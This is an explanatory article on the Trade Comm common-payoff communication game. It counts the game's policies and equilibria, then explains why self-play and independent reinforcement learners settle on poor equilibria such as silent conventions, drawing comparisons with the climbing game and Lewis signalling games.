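# Why self-play settles on poor equilibria in common-payoff trading games, and what has been tried

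## The trading game and the terms needed to follow it

Trade Comm is a small two-player game that researchers use to test whether learning algorithms can teach artificial agents to cooperate. Each player holds an item that the other cannot see. The players exchange one word each, then each privately asks for a swap, and both earn a point if the two requests fit together. They can succeed by agreeing on a word for every item, sending the word for the item they hold, and asking for the item the other player named. Heymann and Lanctot (2025) chose the game for their experiments in *Learning in Games with Progressive Hiding* because this is easy for a person to work out but appears quite challenging for algorithms that learn by trial and error.

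Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced Trade Comm in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021), a paper on teams whose members must act separately. Sokota's 2020 master's thesis, which has the same title, describes the rules more fully. The game is also in OpenSpiel, a library of games and algorithms for research on learning. OpenSpiel's *Available games* lists it as a simple "emergent communication" game, meaning that the words have no meaning at the start and the players have to give them one. The same entry refers to players with "different utilities", which is misleading because both players always receive the same reward under the published rules.

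### The rules

A round goes as follows.

1. Each player receives one item, drawn at random from that player's own pile. Every item is equally likely, the two draws are independent, and a player sees only its own item.
2. Player 1 sends one word from a fixed list. Player 2 sees it.
3. Player 2 sends one word from the same list. Player 1 sees it.
4. Both players, at the same moment and in private, request a swap. A request names one item to give and one item to get, and every such pair is open to both players.

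Both players receive 1 if player 1 asks to give the item it holds for the item player 2 holds, and player 2 asks for the same swap from its own side. Otherwise both receive 0. Heymann and Lanctot write this as a product of four conditions. With s1 and s2 for the items the two players hold, the reward is

[player 1 gives s1] × [player 1 gets s2] × [player 2 gives s2] × [player 2 gets s1]

where each bracket counts as 1 if the request matches and 0 if it does not. One wrong entry out of four makes the whole product zero, so a near miss earns the same as a wild guess.

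Because the piles are separate, both players may hold the same item, in which case the correct request is to swap it for an identical one. The rules also allow a player to offer an item it does not hold. Such a request can never earn anything, but a learning agent has to discover that from experience. Each player can get its own "give" entry right without help, but the right "get" entry depends on an item that only the other player has seen and can communicate only through a single word.

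The game has two settings, the number of items and the number of words. Sokota used fifteen of each in the thesis. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses ten of each, and Heymann and Lanctot used as few as two of each. When there are as many words as items, each player has just enough words to tell the other what it holds, and optimal play earns 1 in every round. With fewer words than items, at least two items must share a word, and no strategy can succeed on every deal.

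With fifteen items, each player has 225 requests to choose from. If both picked at random, they would make a successful trade about once in 50,000 rounds.

### One round, played twice

Suppose there are three items (an apple, a book and a cup) and three words ("red", "green" and "blue"). The words are only labels and don't refer to colours. Here are two possible codes.

| Item | Word in code A | Word in code B |
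|---|---|---|
| apple | red | blue |
| book | green | red |
| cup | blue | green |

Player 1 receives the apple and player 2 the cup. In the first version of the round, both players use code A. Player 1 sends "red". Player 2 looks up "red", sees that it means the apple, and sends "blue" for its own cup. Player 1 looks up "blue" and sees that it means the cup. Player 1 requests to give the apple and get the cup, while player 2 requests to give the cup and get the apple. All four conditions hold, so both players receive a payoff of 1.

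The trade fails if the players hold the same items but player 2 uses code B while player 1 still uses code A. Player 1 sends "red" as before, but "red" means the book in code B, so player 2 thinks player 1 has a book. Player 2 then sends "green", its word for the cup, which player 1 takes to mean the book. Player 1 asks to swap the apple for a book, and player 2 asks to swap the cup for a book. Neither player has a book, so both receive 0.

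The unlucky deal is not to blame. Codes A and B disagree about every word, so this pair would fail on all nine possible deals. Yet there is nothing wrong with either code, and with a partner who shared it each player would succeed every time. (For the same reason, two agents that learned the game in separate training runs may be unable to trade with each other.)

*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) describes the players' goal as finding a bijection, a one-to-one pairing, between items, words and trade proposals. In practice, each player needs two mappings. The first maps the item it holds to the word it sends, and must give each item a different word. The second maps its own item and the word it heard to the swap it requests. Each player's first mapping must be compatible with the other player's second. The players can send words in different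 codes, as long as each interprets the other's word correctly.

Three items and three words allow six one-to-one codes, and all six work equally well under the rules. Whichever code the players use is a *convention*, meaning one of several equally good ways to match their behaviour, each of which works only if both players use it.

### Policies and what they depend on

A *policy* is a rule that gives one player's action for each of that player's possible *information states*. Sokota defines an information state as the record of a player's own observations and actions so far. In the small example, when player 1 picks a word, its information state is just the item it holds, so there are three possibilities. When it makes its request, its information state also includes the word it sent and the word it heard, as in "held the apple, sent red, heard blue", and there are 27 possibilities. Player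 2 hears a word before sending its own, so it has nine possible information states at that point, one for each combination of item and word heard. It also has 27 when it makes its request.

A full policy specifies what a player does in every situation, including those a sensible player would never bring about. Under Code A, player 1 sends "red" when it holds the apple, but its policy must still specify what it would request if it held the apple and had sent "green". This is partly why the number of policies grows so fast with the number of items. A policy may also involve chance, such as sending "red" half the time and "blue" the other half.

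A *joint policy* consists of one policy for each player. For example, both players might use code A, or player 1 might use code A while player 2 uses code B. Only a joint policy has a score, because what code A earns depends on what the other player does.

### Shared reward and the problem of choosing together

Trade Comm is a *common-payoff game*, meaning that all players always receive the same reward, whereas most of the familiar puzzles of game theory come from conflicting interests. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two suspects serves less time by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. In Trade Comm, player 1 can gain nothing by misleading player 2 about its item, because player 1 loses every point that player 2 loses.

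Sokota uses a story about two hikers to explain the remaining difficulty. Alice and Bob lose each other on a mountain and have no phone signal, so each must decide alone whether to walk on to the summit or go back to the car. The outcome is worth 2 to each of them if both go to the summit, 1 if both go to the car, and 0 if they go to different places. They agree about which outcome is best. But if Alice expects Bob to go to the car, she should go there too, because going to the summit alone would give them each 0 instead of 1.

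Alice's choice in that case is a *best response*, a policy that earns the most against a fixed policy of the other player, or against a fixed mixture of policies. In Trade Comm, a best response to a partner who sends and interprets words by code B is to use code B too. Once the partner's policy is fixed, finding a best response is a problem for one decision-maker, because the partner's words and requests become part of the environment, like the random deal.

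A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy in which each player's policy is a best response to the other's, so neither player can do better by changing its own policy alone. Both hikers going to the summit is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to the car. In a third equilibrium, each hiker goes to the car with probability 2/3 and to the summit with probability 1/3. Either destination then earns 2/3 on average, so neither hiker has a reason to change, although both would do better if they always met at the car. An equilibrium can also be arbitrarily bad. In Sokota's example, meeting at the car is still a Nash equilibrium when its value is lowered to minus ten billion and a missed meeting is one point worse than that.

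In any common-payoff game, every best joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, because if one player could raise the shared payoff by changing only their own policy, the joint policy would not be the best. But a Nash equilibrium is not always a best joint policy, as the hikers example shows. A *poor equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium with a lower payoff than the best joint policy.

If both players in the example use code A, they earn 1 every time. Neither can improve on that, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the same is true if both use code B. The mismatched pair, with player 1 on code A and player 2 on code B, is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise the score from 0 to 1 by adopting the other's code. This works only if the other player stays put. If both switch, player 1 ends up on code B and player 2 on code A, and they fail again. The shared reward gives both players a reason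 to match but no way to decide which of them should switch.

Mismatched codes are unstable, but Trade Comm also has poor equilibria. In some of these, both players ignore the words, which yields only a small fraction of the best score when there are many items.

### How agents learn the game

The hikers cannot talk before they choose, but the designer of a Trade Comm team can coordinate the agents before play. Sokota treats the game as a problem of *decentralized control*, in which a single person or organisation specifies all the agents, wants the highest total reward, and may coordinate their training in any way. During training the agents may even share information that the rules of the game forbid them to share, but in actual play each must act only on its own information state. Sokota separates this from the problem of cooperating with partners built by someone else, and from settings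 where communication has to arise without prior coordination.

A designer with that much freedom could write code A into both agents, so solving Trade Comm doesn't require a learning algorithm. The game is a useful test because anyone can work out the best score in advance, so a shortfall has to come from the algorithm. Finding even an approximately best joint policy is NEXP-complete in the worst case, which rules out any algorithm that is both fast and reliable on every game of this kind. That result does not explain failures on Trade Comm, where a best joint policy fits in a three-line table.

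The agents usually learn through *self-play*, playing with each other or with copies of themselves, without human partners or sample conversations to imitate. The simplest form is *independent learning*, in which each agent runs its own reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and treats the other as part of the environment.

In Q-learning, one standard method, the agent keeps an estimate of the reward still to come for every combination of information state and action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries one at random. After each action, it moves the estimate for that state and action a little towards the sum of the reward it just received and the highest estimate at its next decision.

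Suppose player 1 held the apple, sent "red", heard "blue" and requested the cup. The number for that request in that information state moves towards 1 if the trade succeeds and towards 0 if it fails. Sending "red" brings no direct reward. Its number depends on the numbers of the requests that come after it, so a word gets a high number only if requests with high numbers have tended to follow it. Whether they do depends on how player 2 interprets "red", which player 1 never observes directly. Player 2 is meanwhile adjusting its own numbers in the same way, so player 1's environment keeps changing while it learns.

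## How many policies there are, and what the poor equilibria pay

Trade Comm is simple enough that we can count its policies and calculate the payoffs of its equilibria by hand. Both calculations are easiest when there are as many words as items, so let I be the number of each.

### Counting the policies

The count includes only deterministic policies, and it ignores what a player would do in situations that their own policy rules out, such as those that follow a word they would not send.

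Player 1 picks one of I words for each of its I items, which it can do in I^I ways. When it makes its request, it knows its own item and the word it heard. That gives I² situations with I² possible requests in each, so there are (I²)^(I²) = I^(2I²) ways to choose the requests. Multiplying the two numbers gives I^(I + 2I²) policies.

Player 2 has more policies because it hears a word before it speaks. It can assign words to the I² combinations of item and word heard in I^(I²) ways. Its request depends on the same I² combinations, which multiplies the count by I^(2I²), for a total of I^(3I²).

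Very few of the resulting joint policies are optimal. To succeed on every deal, player 1 needs a one-to-one code, of which there are I!. Player 2 also needs a one-to-one code but can use a different one after each word it hears, which gives (I!)^I possibilities. Once both players' codes are fixed, only one request is correct in each situation, so there are (I!)^(I+1) optimal joint policies.

| Items and words | Policies for player 1 | Policies for player 2 | Joint policies | Best joint policies |
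|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2^10 = 1,024 | 2^12 = 4,096 | 2^22 = 4,194,304 | 8 |
| 3 | 3^21, about 10 billion | 3^27, about 7.6 trillion | 3^48, about 8 × 10^22 | 1,296 |
| 15 | a 547-digit number | a 794-digit number | a 1,341-digit number | a 194-digit number |

With two items, player 1 has two one-to-one codes, and player 2 has two after hearing the first word and two after hearing the second, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 optimal joint policies. With three items, about one joint policy in 6 × 10^19 is optimal.

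*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, by Luke Marris and colleagues, gives a far smaller figure of I^4 deterministic policies per player, or 81 with three items. That can't be the number of complete policies, because player 1 has 27 ways to assign words to three items, and each can be combined with 9^9 ways to choose the requests. The figure may instead count the ways a single round can go from one player's side, since I items, I words and I² requests multiply to I^4. The difference affects how hard the search appears, because a computer could try all 81 policies in an instant.

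### What the general hardness result covers

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) studied decentralized control in general. They proved that, with two or more agents, deciding whether any joint policy earns at least a given total over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. This places the problem among the hardest of those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. For a single agent with a partial view, exact methods take only exponential time.

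The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether square tiles can cover an n-by-n grid so that all neighbouring tiles are compatible. In the game, each agent sees only its own randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if their answers break the rules of the puzzle, or if they saw the same square and named different tiles. They can be sure of losing nothing only if a valid tiling exists and both follow the same one. The description of the game gives n in binary, so one extra digit doubles the side of the grid. A short description can therefore define a game in which the agents have to agree on tiles for an enormous number of squares.

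Trade Comm also requires two players to agree on tables, but a person can easily write these for any number of items, so a worst-case theorem does not explain failures on it. *On the NP-completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* shows a milder result, that finding the best joint strategy in two-player common-payoff games is NP-complete, but this does not explain the failures either.

There are too many policies to try them all, but a learning algorithm doesn't need to if small improvements lead towards a solution. In Trade Comm they often do not, because of the payoffs.

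### The payoff ladder

Two players who make requests completely at random succeed on average once in I^4 rounds. Either player can raise that success rate by a factor of I on its own by always offering the item it holds. If both do so, their expected payoff is 1/I², because each must still guess the other's item and is right with probability 1/I.

They can do better without communicating if they agree in advance on a *silent convention*, which ignores the words and fixes which item is swapped for which. If the apple always goes with the cup, for example, player 1 asks for the cup whenever it holds the apple, and player 2 asks for the apple whenever it holds the cup. Player 1's request is right only when player 2 happens to hold the matching item, which has probability 1/I. But player 2's request is then right as well, so the pair earns 1/I instead of 1/I².

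The players have to use the words to earn more. A code may give several items the same word, which sorts the items into groups. Suppose player 1's code has k1 groups and player 2's has k2. After both have spoken, each player knows its own item and the group that contains the other's item.

When player 1's item comes from a group of a items and player 2's from a group of b items, there are a × b possible combinations, but at most min(a, b) of them can lead to a successful trade. Player 1 knows only its own item and the other player's group, so for each item it might hold, it can ask for just one item from that group. Each of player 1's a items can therefore be part of at most one successful combination, and the same is true of each of player 2's b items. The players can reach the limit by pairing off the items in advance, as in a silent convention confined to these two groups.

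If all of a player's groups are the same size, then a = I/k1 and b = I/k2. There are k1 × k2 pairs of groups, so the number of successful deals is

k1 × k2 × min(I/k1, I/k2) = I × min(k1, k2).

Dividing by the I² equally likely deals gives a payoff of min(k1, k2)/I. This ranges from 1/I with one group each, which is the silent convention's payoff, to 1 with I groups each.

Because this formula takes a minimum, a pair in which only one player's words carry information can earn no more than it would by ignoring words altogether. For example, if player 1 gives every item its own word while player 2 always sends the same word, then k1 = I and k2 = 1, and the pair earns 1/I. Player 2 knows what to ask for, but player 1 has to guess, and the trade fails unless both requests are right. The limit also holds for unequal groups and stochastic policies, because the player who learns nothing from the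 other's word names the right item with probability at most 1/I.

A pair that has learned half of the solution, in which one player speaks clearly and the other understands perfectly, therefore scores the same as a pair with a silent convention. The same thing happens at higher payoffs. With twelve items and two groups of six each, the pair earns 2/12. If player 1 splits its groups until every item has its own word, the payoff stays at 2/12 until player 2 also says more.

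### Three items in full

With three items, a player can sort them into one group of three, a pair and a single item, or three single items. The simple formula does not cover unequal groups, but adding up min(a, b) over all pairs of groups still works. If both players have a pair and a single item, for instance, the sum is min(2,2) + min(2,1) + min(1,2) + min(1,1) = 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. There are nine deals, so the payoff is 5/9.

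| | Player 2: one group | Player 2: a pair and a single | Player 2: three singles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: one group** | 3/9 | 3/9 | 3/9 |
| **Player 1: a pair and a single** | 3/9 | 5/9 | 6/9 |
| **Player 1: three singles** | 3/9 | 6/9 | 9/9 |

A pair of players that starts in the top left corner gains nothing by moving along the first row or down the first column, where only one player signals. The pair earns more only once both players sort their items into at least two groups.

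The table covers only policies in which player 2 uses the same groups whatever it hears. But player 2 speaks second, so it can choose its groups based on what player 1 says. For example, if player 1 names its item exactly, player 2 can use two groups after "red" and only one after "green" or "blue". The pair then succeeds on 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 deals. Other combinations of this kind give payoffs of 7/9 and 8/9.

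### Which of these are equilibria

Every payoff in the table is that of a Nash equilibrium, provided the players pair off their items as well as possible and respond suitably to unused words. To see this, suppose one player changes its policy while the other's stays fixed.

Making a different request does not help, because for any two groups, every item in the smaller group already has a partner and nobody is asking for the items left over in the larger one. Sending a word that belongs to another group makes things worse, since the other player then asks for an item from the wrong group. The only remaining option is to send a word that neither group uses, which also gains nothing if the other player treats each such word as equivalent to one already in use.

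Whether the 5/9 joint policy is an equilibrium depends on how the players respond to unused words. Suppose both players send "red" for the apple or the book and "green" for the cup, and never send "blue". When player 1 holds the cup and player 2 holds the book, player 2 hears "green" and knows that player 1 has the cup. Player 2 sends "red", but player 1 always asks for the apple when it holds the cup and hears "red", so the trade fails. Player 2 could use "blue" to mean "book", but it gains nothing by doing so if player 1 treats "blue" like "red". If player 1 instead asked for the book on hearing "blue", player 2 could raise the payoff from 5/9 to 6/9 by changing only its own policy, so the original joint policy would not be an equilibrium.

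An untrained response to a new word may be random instead. The exact best responses in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* choose uniformly at random among all legal actions in situations that never come up against the policies they answer. With three items, a random request is right one time in nine. In the 5/9 case, this breaks the equilibrium by a small margin, because player 2 was certain to fail with the book after "green" and now has a 1/9 chance if it sends "blue". This deal comes up one time in nine, so the average payoff rises by 1/81. Random responses strengthen a silent convention in which each player always sends the same word. A player who tries a new word cuts its chance of a trade from 1/3 to 1/27, since the partner's request is now random and the player still has to guess the partner's item.

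Some equilibria are worse than the silent convention. The worst has a payoff of zero, which is less than players would get by guessing. In it, both players always offer an item they do not hold, whatever they hear. Every trade fails, and neither player can fix this alone because the other's offer remains impossible. This is a Nash equilibrium, but a fragile one, since offering the item one holds can never do worse and would do better against almost any other partner. Sokota's thesis notes that common-payoff games in general can have equilibria that score below what players could earn without coordinating.

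Guessing is also an equilibrium. If player 2 ignores the words, sends nothing informative and asks for a random item, its request is right with probability 1/I whatever player 1 does, and player 1 can only guess too. Deterministic policies can form a similar equilibrium. If both players offer what they hold and always ask for the apple, they succeed only when both have an apple. Player 1 can't do better, because player 2 never asks for anything else and player 1 doesn't know what player 2 is holding.

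With three items, the score of a deterministic joint policy is always a multiple of 1/9, and there is an equilibrium at each of the ten possible scores. In every row except the first, both players offer the item they hold.

| Payoff | An equilibrium that earns it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both players always offer an item they do not hold |
| 1/9 | Both always ask for the apple |
| 2/9 | Both ask for the book if they hold the book, and otherwise for the apple |
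| 3/9 | Both follow a silent convention |
| 4/9 | Player 1 names its item exactly; player 2 has two groups after "red" and one after any other word |
| 5/9 | Both use one word for the apple and the book, and another for the cup |
| 6/9 | One player does this, while the other names its item exactly |
| 7/9 | Player 1 names its item exactly; player 2 does so too, except after "blue", when it has one group |
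| 8/9 | The same, but player 2 has two groups after "blue" |
| 9/9 | Both always name their items exactly |

The same constructions work for any number of items. With fifteen items there are 226 possible scores, from 0 to 225 successful deals, and poor equilibria reach every score except 225.

Silent conventions are especially common. There are I! ways to pair off the items, and since both players ignore the words, they can send any words. Player 1 can choose its words in I^I ways and player 2 in I^(I²) ways, so I! × I^(I + I²) joint policies follow a silent convention. With three items, there are 3,188,646 of these, or about 2,460 for every best joint policy. With fifteen items, there are more than 10^100 for every best joint policy.

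All of these are equilibria, even those in which both players send perfectly informative words. If player 2's request depends only on its own item, only I of the I² deals can succeed, however much player 1 learns from player 2's word. The same argument applies with the players reversed. These ratios show how many equilibria there are where learning can get stuck, but they don't give the odds that a learning algorithm ends up at a silent convention, since algorithms don't choose policies at random.

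### Two baselines for reading a score

*Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) uses twelve items and twelve words, and gives 1/144 as the best score without coordination. Sokota's thesis gives 1/225 for the version with fifteen of each. Both figures equal 1/I², the expected score from guessing, where I is the number of items. They are correct for players who have agreed on nothing, but they are a low baseline for agents that train together. Such agents can coordinate on a convention without communicating and score 1/12 in the smaller game or 1/15 in the larger one.

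With twelve items, a pair could therefore score twelve times the published baseline without learning to use words. A score of exactly 1/12 is ambiguous because a pair can earn it whether neither player communicates or only one does. Only an expected payoff above 1/12 shows that each player's words carry information that the other uses.

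## Why learning stops at a poor equilibrium

Agents settle on a poor equilibrium in Trade Comm partly because the game has a great many, and partly because learning leads them to one and then gives them no reason to leave. This can happen even when both players compute exact best responses, without rare rewards or noisy estimates.

### Taking turns to improve

In alternating maximisation, player 1 computes a best response to player 2's current policy, player 2 computes a best response to player 1's new policy, and they continue until neither can improve. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* notes that this always leads to a Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. A game with two items (an apple and a book) and two words ("red" and "green") shows how the players can end up at a poor equilibrium.

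| Step | What the player now does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both players choose words and requests at random | 1/16 |
| Player 1 responds | Always sends "red", offers the item it holds and asks for the other kind | 1/8 |
| Player 2 responds | Does the same | 1/2 |
| Player 1 responds again | Finds no improvement | 1/2 |

Each step is optimal. At first player 2's requests are random, so player 1's word makes no difference and any guess about player 2's item is equally good. Player 1 settles on always asking for the kind of item it does not hold. Only deals in which the players hold different items can then succeed, and player 2 wins all of them by also asking for the kind it does not hold. Learning stops there, with the players following a convention that does not depend on the word.

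The outcome could have been better, because player 1's first response was one of many that tied. Leaving aside situations its own policy rules out, player 1 has 4 ways to assign words and 16 ways to choose what to ask for, and all 64 combinations earn 1/8 against a random partner. In 8 of them, player 1 uses a different word for each item and asks for different items after hearing different words. Player 2 could answer any of these 8 with a perfect code. If player 1 breaks ties at random, it picks one of them one time in eight. With three items the chance falls to about one in 410, and with twelve items to less than one in 10^55. Best responses do not favour these combinations, because using different words for different items earns nothing extra when the partner ignores the words.

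### Four changes before the first gain

Players can earn more than they would under a silent convention only if both send informative words and both act on what they hear. If they start by always sending "red", at least four entries in their policies have to change. The table shows one order in which these changes can happen with two items.

| Change | Payoff afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (silent convention) | 2/4 |
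| Player 1 sends "green" when it holds the book | 2/4 |
| Player 2 sends "green" when it holds the apple and has heard "red" | 2/4 |
| Player 1 asks for the apple when it holds the apple and hears "green" | 2/4 |
| Player 2 asks for the apple when it holds the apple and has heard "red" | 3/4 |

The first three changes don't raise the payoff, so a player looking only for improvements has no reason to make them, or to keep one it has made by accident. The order also matters. If player 2 makes the last change first, the payoff drops to 1/4, because player 2 now asks for an apple whenever it holds one, while player 1 never asks for an apple when it has one to give. In the table, each player treats "green" like "red" until it learns otherwise. If it instead responded to an unfamiliar word at random, the first change would lower the payoff too.

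A silent convention remains an equilibrium even when both players name their items exactly. Suppose player 1 then begins to act on player 2's word in a fraction s of rounds, and player 2 begins to act on player 1's word in a fraction t. With I items, the payoff is

1/I + s × t × (1 − 1/I).

Listening therefore helps only if the partner listens too. With twelve items and a partner who listens in 1% of rounds, switching from never listening to always listening raises the payoff by less than 0.01.

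### What a learner can tell from its rewards

Reinforcement learners learn from the rewards they receive rather than by computing best responses, and in Trade Comm rewards are rare at first. With twelve items, random play produces a successful trade once in 20,736 rounds, so a hundred million random rounds would contain about 4,800 successes. A trade can succeed with any of 20,736 combinations of two items and two words, so most combinations would never occur in a successful round.

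Agents do not stay random for that long, because each can learn alone to offer the item it holds, which improves the odds to 1/144. The pair can then reach 1/12 with either a silent convention or a one-way code, where one player names its item and the other understands. Both routes require the players to make matching changes. If the silent convention comes first, steps towards a code are no longer rewarded, as in the table above. A one-way code is a better start because, once player 2 always asks for the right item, every correct request by player 1 earns a reward the pair can learn from.

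Starting a code is hard because each agent judges its actions by their average results. While player 2 reacts to words at random, "red" and "green" have the same average value for player 1, whatever it holds. Player 2's requests also do equally well whether or not they depend on the word, as long as player 1 chooses words at random. Neither player can therefore tell from these averages that a code would help. Small differences do arise by chance, but player 1's may not favor the same code as player 2's.

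The partner's learning also makes it harder for an agent to learn. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) lists reasons why independent learners fail to coordinate. One is that an agent cannot tell whether a bad result came from its partner's new policy, a random experiment by its partner, or chance in the game itself. If each of n agents experiments with probability ε, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − ε)^n, or 19% for two agents that each experiment 10% of the time. An agent that adapts too quickly to its partner's experiments can unlearn a good policy, and its partner may then adapt to that mistake.

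Early successes also count for more than later ones. Suppose an agent starts with a credit of 1 for each of three words, adds 1 to a word's credit each time it succeeds, and chooses words with probabilities proportional to their credits. The first success raises that word's probability from 1/3 to 1/2, but after a hundred successes, one more hardly matters. Q-learning has a similar bias if agents explore less over time. Claus and Boutilier (1998) point out in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* that as exploration declines, agents take longer and longer to move from an established pattern to a better one.

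Learners do not always end up ignoring words. An agent with no reason to prefer any word still has to send one, and if it picks one of twelve words at random for each of twelve items, it will use about eight different words on average. The partner can learn to interpret some of these, which would leave the pair with a partial code.

Having several equally good codes is not enough to cause failure either. Claus and Boutilier tested two agents on a game with two actions, in which both earned 10 if their actions matched and 0 if they didn't. Independent learners coordinated quickly, and settled on each of the two conventions in about half of 100 trials. As soon as one agent in that game favours an action, the other can earn more by favouring it too, whereas in Trade Comm a player may start to favour a code without its partner gaining anything by following it.

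### Safe actions and risky ones

Much of the research on failed coordination concerns another problem, in which an agent is penalized for trying its part of the best joint action alone. Claus and Boutilier's climbing game is the standard example. Agents A and B choose at the same time, and both receive the payoff shown.

| | A plays a0 | A plays a1 | A plays a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B plays b0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
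| **B plays b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **B plays b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11. But if A chooses at random, B's actions b0, b1 and b2 earn −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 on average, as Matignon and colleagues calculate. B therefore switches to b2, and A switches to a2 for the same reason. The pair now earns 5, but this is not an equilibrium, because B finds that b1 pays 6 while A plays a2. A then finds that a1 pays 7. Neither can improve on that alone, so they stop there. Claus and Boutilier's agents followed this path in their experiments.

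Researchers call this *relative overgeneralisation*. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) defines it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium to a better one because each agent's action in the worse one does better when the others act arbitrarily. The paper shows that this also affects policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions in small steps towards higher reward.

To get from a payoff of 7 to 11, the agents must first take a heavy loss. If B plays only b0 and b1, a0 is A's best action only when B plays b0 in more than 77% of rounds. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a milder example, in which the best action yields 3 if both agents take it and −6 if only one does. It looks better than the other actions only if the partner takes it more than 2/5 of the time, but an agent choosing at random among the three actions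 takes it only 1/3 of the time.

More information during training does not necessarily help. Some methods give the agents a centralised critic, which estimates the value of their actions from what all of them do. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that in the climbing game such a critic changes the policies in the same direction, on average, as separate critics that each use information from only one agent. The centralised critic can learn that a0 and b0 work well together, but each agent still has to choose its own action against its partner's current behaviour.

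Game E of the Tiny Hanabi Suite, a set of six very small common-payoff games by Neil Burch and Nolan Bard, combines a safe action with a need to communicate. Each player receives one of two cards. Player 1 chooses A, B or C. Player 2 sees the choice and answers with a, b or c. The payoffs are in the appendix of *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*:

| Cards (player 1, player 2) | After A | After B | After C |
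|---|---|---|---|
| I, i | a pays 10 | b pays 8, a and c pay 4 | a pays 10 |
| I, ii | c pays 10 | b pays 8, a and c pay 4 | c pays 10 |
| II, i | c pays 10 | b pays 8, a and c pay 4 | every answer pays 0 |
| II, ii | a pays 10 | b pays 8, a and c pay 4 | a pays 10 |

Answers not shown earn 0. B followed by b earns 8 whatever the cards. The players can earn 10 every time if player 1 plays C with card I and A with card II, and player 2 infers the card from the action. But if player 2 answers at random, B earns 5.33 on average, while the other two actions earn at most 3.33. Even after player 2 has learned to answer B with b, player 1 gains by switching from B only if player 2 answers the new action correctly more than 80% of the time.

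Trade Comm has no equivalent of B or of the −30 in the climbing game. A failed trade pays 0, and the table of four changes shows that agents can leave a silent convention without any step lowering the payoff. But useful changes can earn the same payoff as useless ones, so the agents can't tell them apart.

Because of this difference, a fix for one trap may not work on the other. An optimistic learner judges an action by the best result it has ever produced, on the assumption that the partner will learn to do its part. In tests by Matignon and colleagues, distributed Q-learning, a method of this kind, found the best outcome of the climbing game in every trial, compared with 16% of trials for ordinary Q-learning. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) likewise reports that optimistic updates reached the best outcome where the unmodified method reached a worse one. But in Trade Comm,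 whatever a player holds and hears, every request that offers its own item could have earned 1 with the right deal and the right partner. A fully optimistic learner would eventually rate all twelve of these requests equally, and all twelve words too.

### Results from signalling games

Philosophers and mathematicians have studied a simpler version of the communication problem, in signalling games of the kind David Lewis described in 1969. A sender observes one of several states and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both earn a reward if the act fits the state. The signals have no meaning at the start.

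Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, analysed players who each choose an action with a probability proportional to the rewards it has earned. In an urn model of this rule, the sender has an urn for each state, with balls for the signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls for the acts. Each player draws a ball, takes the action it stands for and puts the ball back. After a success, each adds another ball of the same kind.

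Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that this simple rule always leads to a perfect code when there are two states, two signals and two acts. Hu and colleagues showed that it can fail to do so in larger games. The expected payoff still tends to rise, but the players can settle on an imperfect code. In a three-state game, for example, the sender may use "red" for both the apple and the book, and use "green" and "blue" interchangeably for the cup. The receiver has to guess after "red", so the players succeed in 2/3 of rounds.

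Each time the sender uses "blue" for the cup, it strengthens the receiver's habit of taking "blue" to mean the cup. A sender who tries "blue" for the book fails and earns no reward, so it doesn't learn to move the word to the book, even though the cup doesn't need two words.

Hu and colleagues characterise the imperfect codes that can survive. If each state is linked to every signal still used for it, each connected group must contain either just one state or just one signal. Learning can end at any such pattern with positive probability, but the theorem does not give its value. The success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of states. One of their examples has an efficiency of 80%, which would result from five states in four groups. With twelve states there may be as few as two groups, one with eleven states sharing a signal and the other with eleven signals for a single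 state. The players would then succeed in 1/6 of rounds.

On average, this learning process follows a replicator equation, a standard model of evolution in which types with above-average success become more common. Here the types are pairs of a state and a signal. The result can therefore also be read as one about evolution, in which growth in proportion to success can keep raising the average payoff and still end at an imperfect code.

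Players can keep a perfect code more easily than they can find one. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) studied a broader class of games in which sender and receiver may have different interests. They considered equilibria in which every type of sender has its own signal, and showed that small steps towards higher payoff lead back to such an equilibrium from nearby exactly when it is strict, meaning that any change by one player makes that player worse off. Two standard learning methods are therefore sure to reach a strict equilibrium of this kind if they start close enough. A perfect code in Lewis's game is strict, because changing any signal or act causes a failure.

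Trade Comm is harder than a Lewis game because both players send and both must act. The pair therefore has to solve two signalling problems, and it earns a reward only when both requests are right. With twelve items, random play succeeds on average once in 12 rounds of a Lewis game and once in 20,736 rounds of Trade Comm. If communication in one direction is still no better than guessing, the pair misses eleven out of twelve rewards that the other direction would have earned.

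The receiver in Lewis's game knows only the signal, whereas each player in Trade Comm can also base its request on its own item. This makes silent conventions possible even in the two-item game, so the guarantee for two states doesn't apply to Trade Comm.

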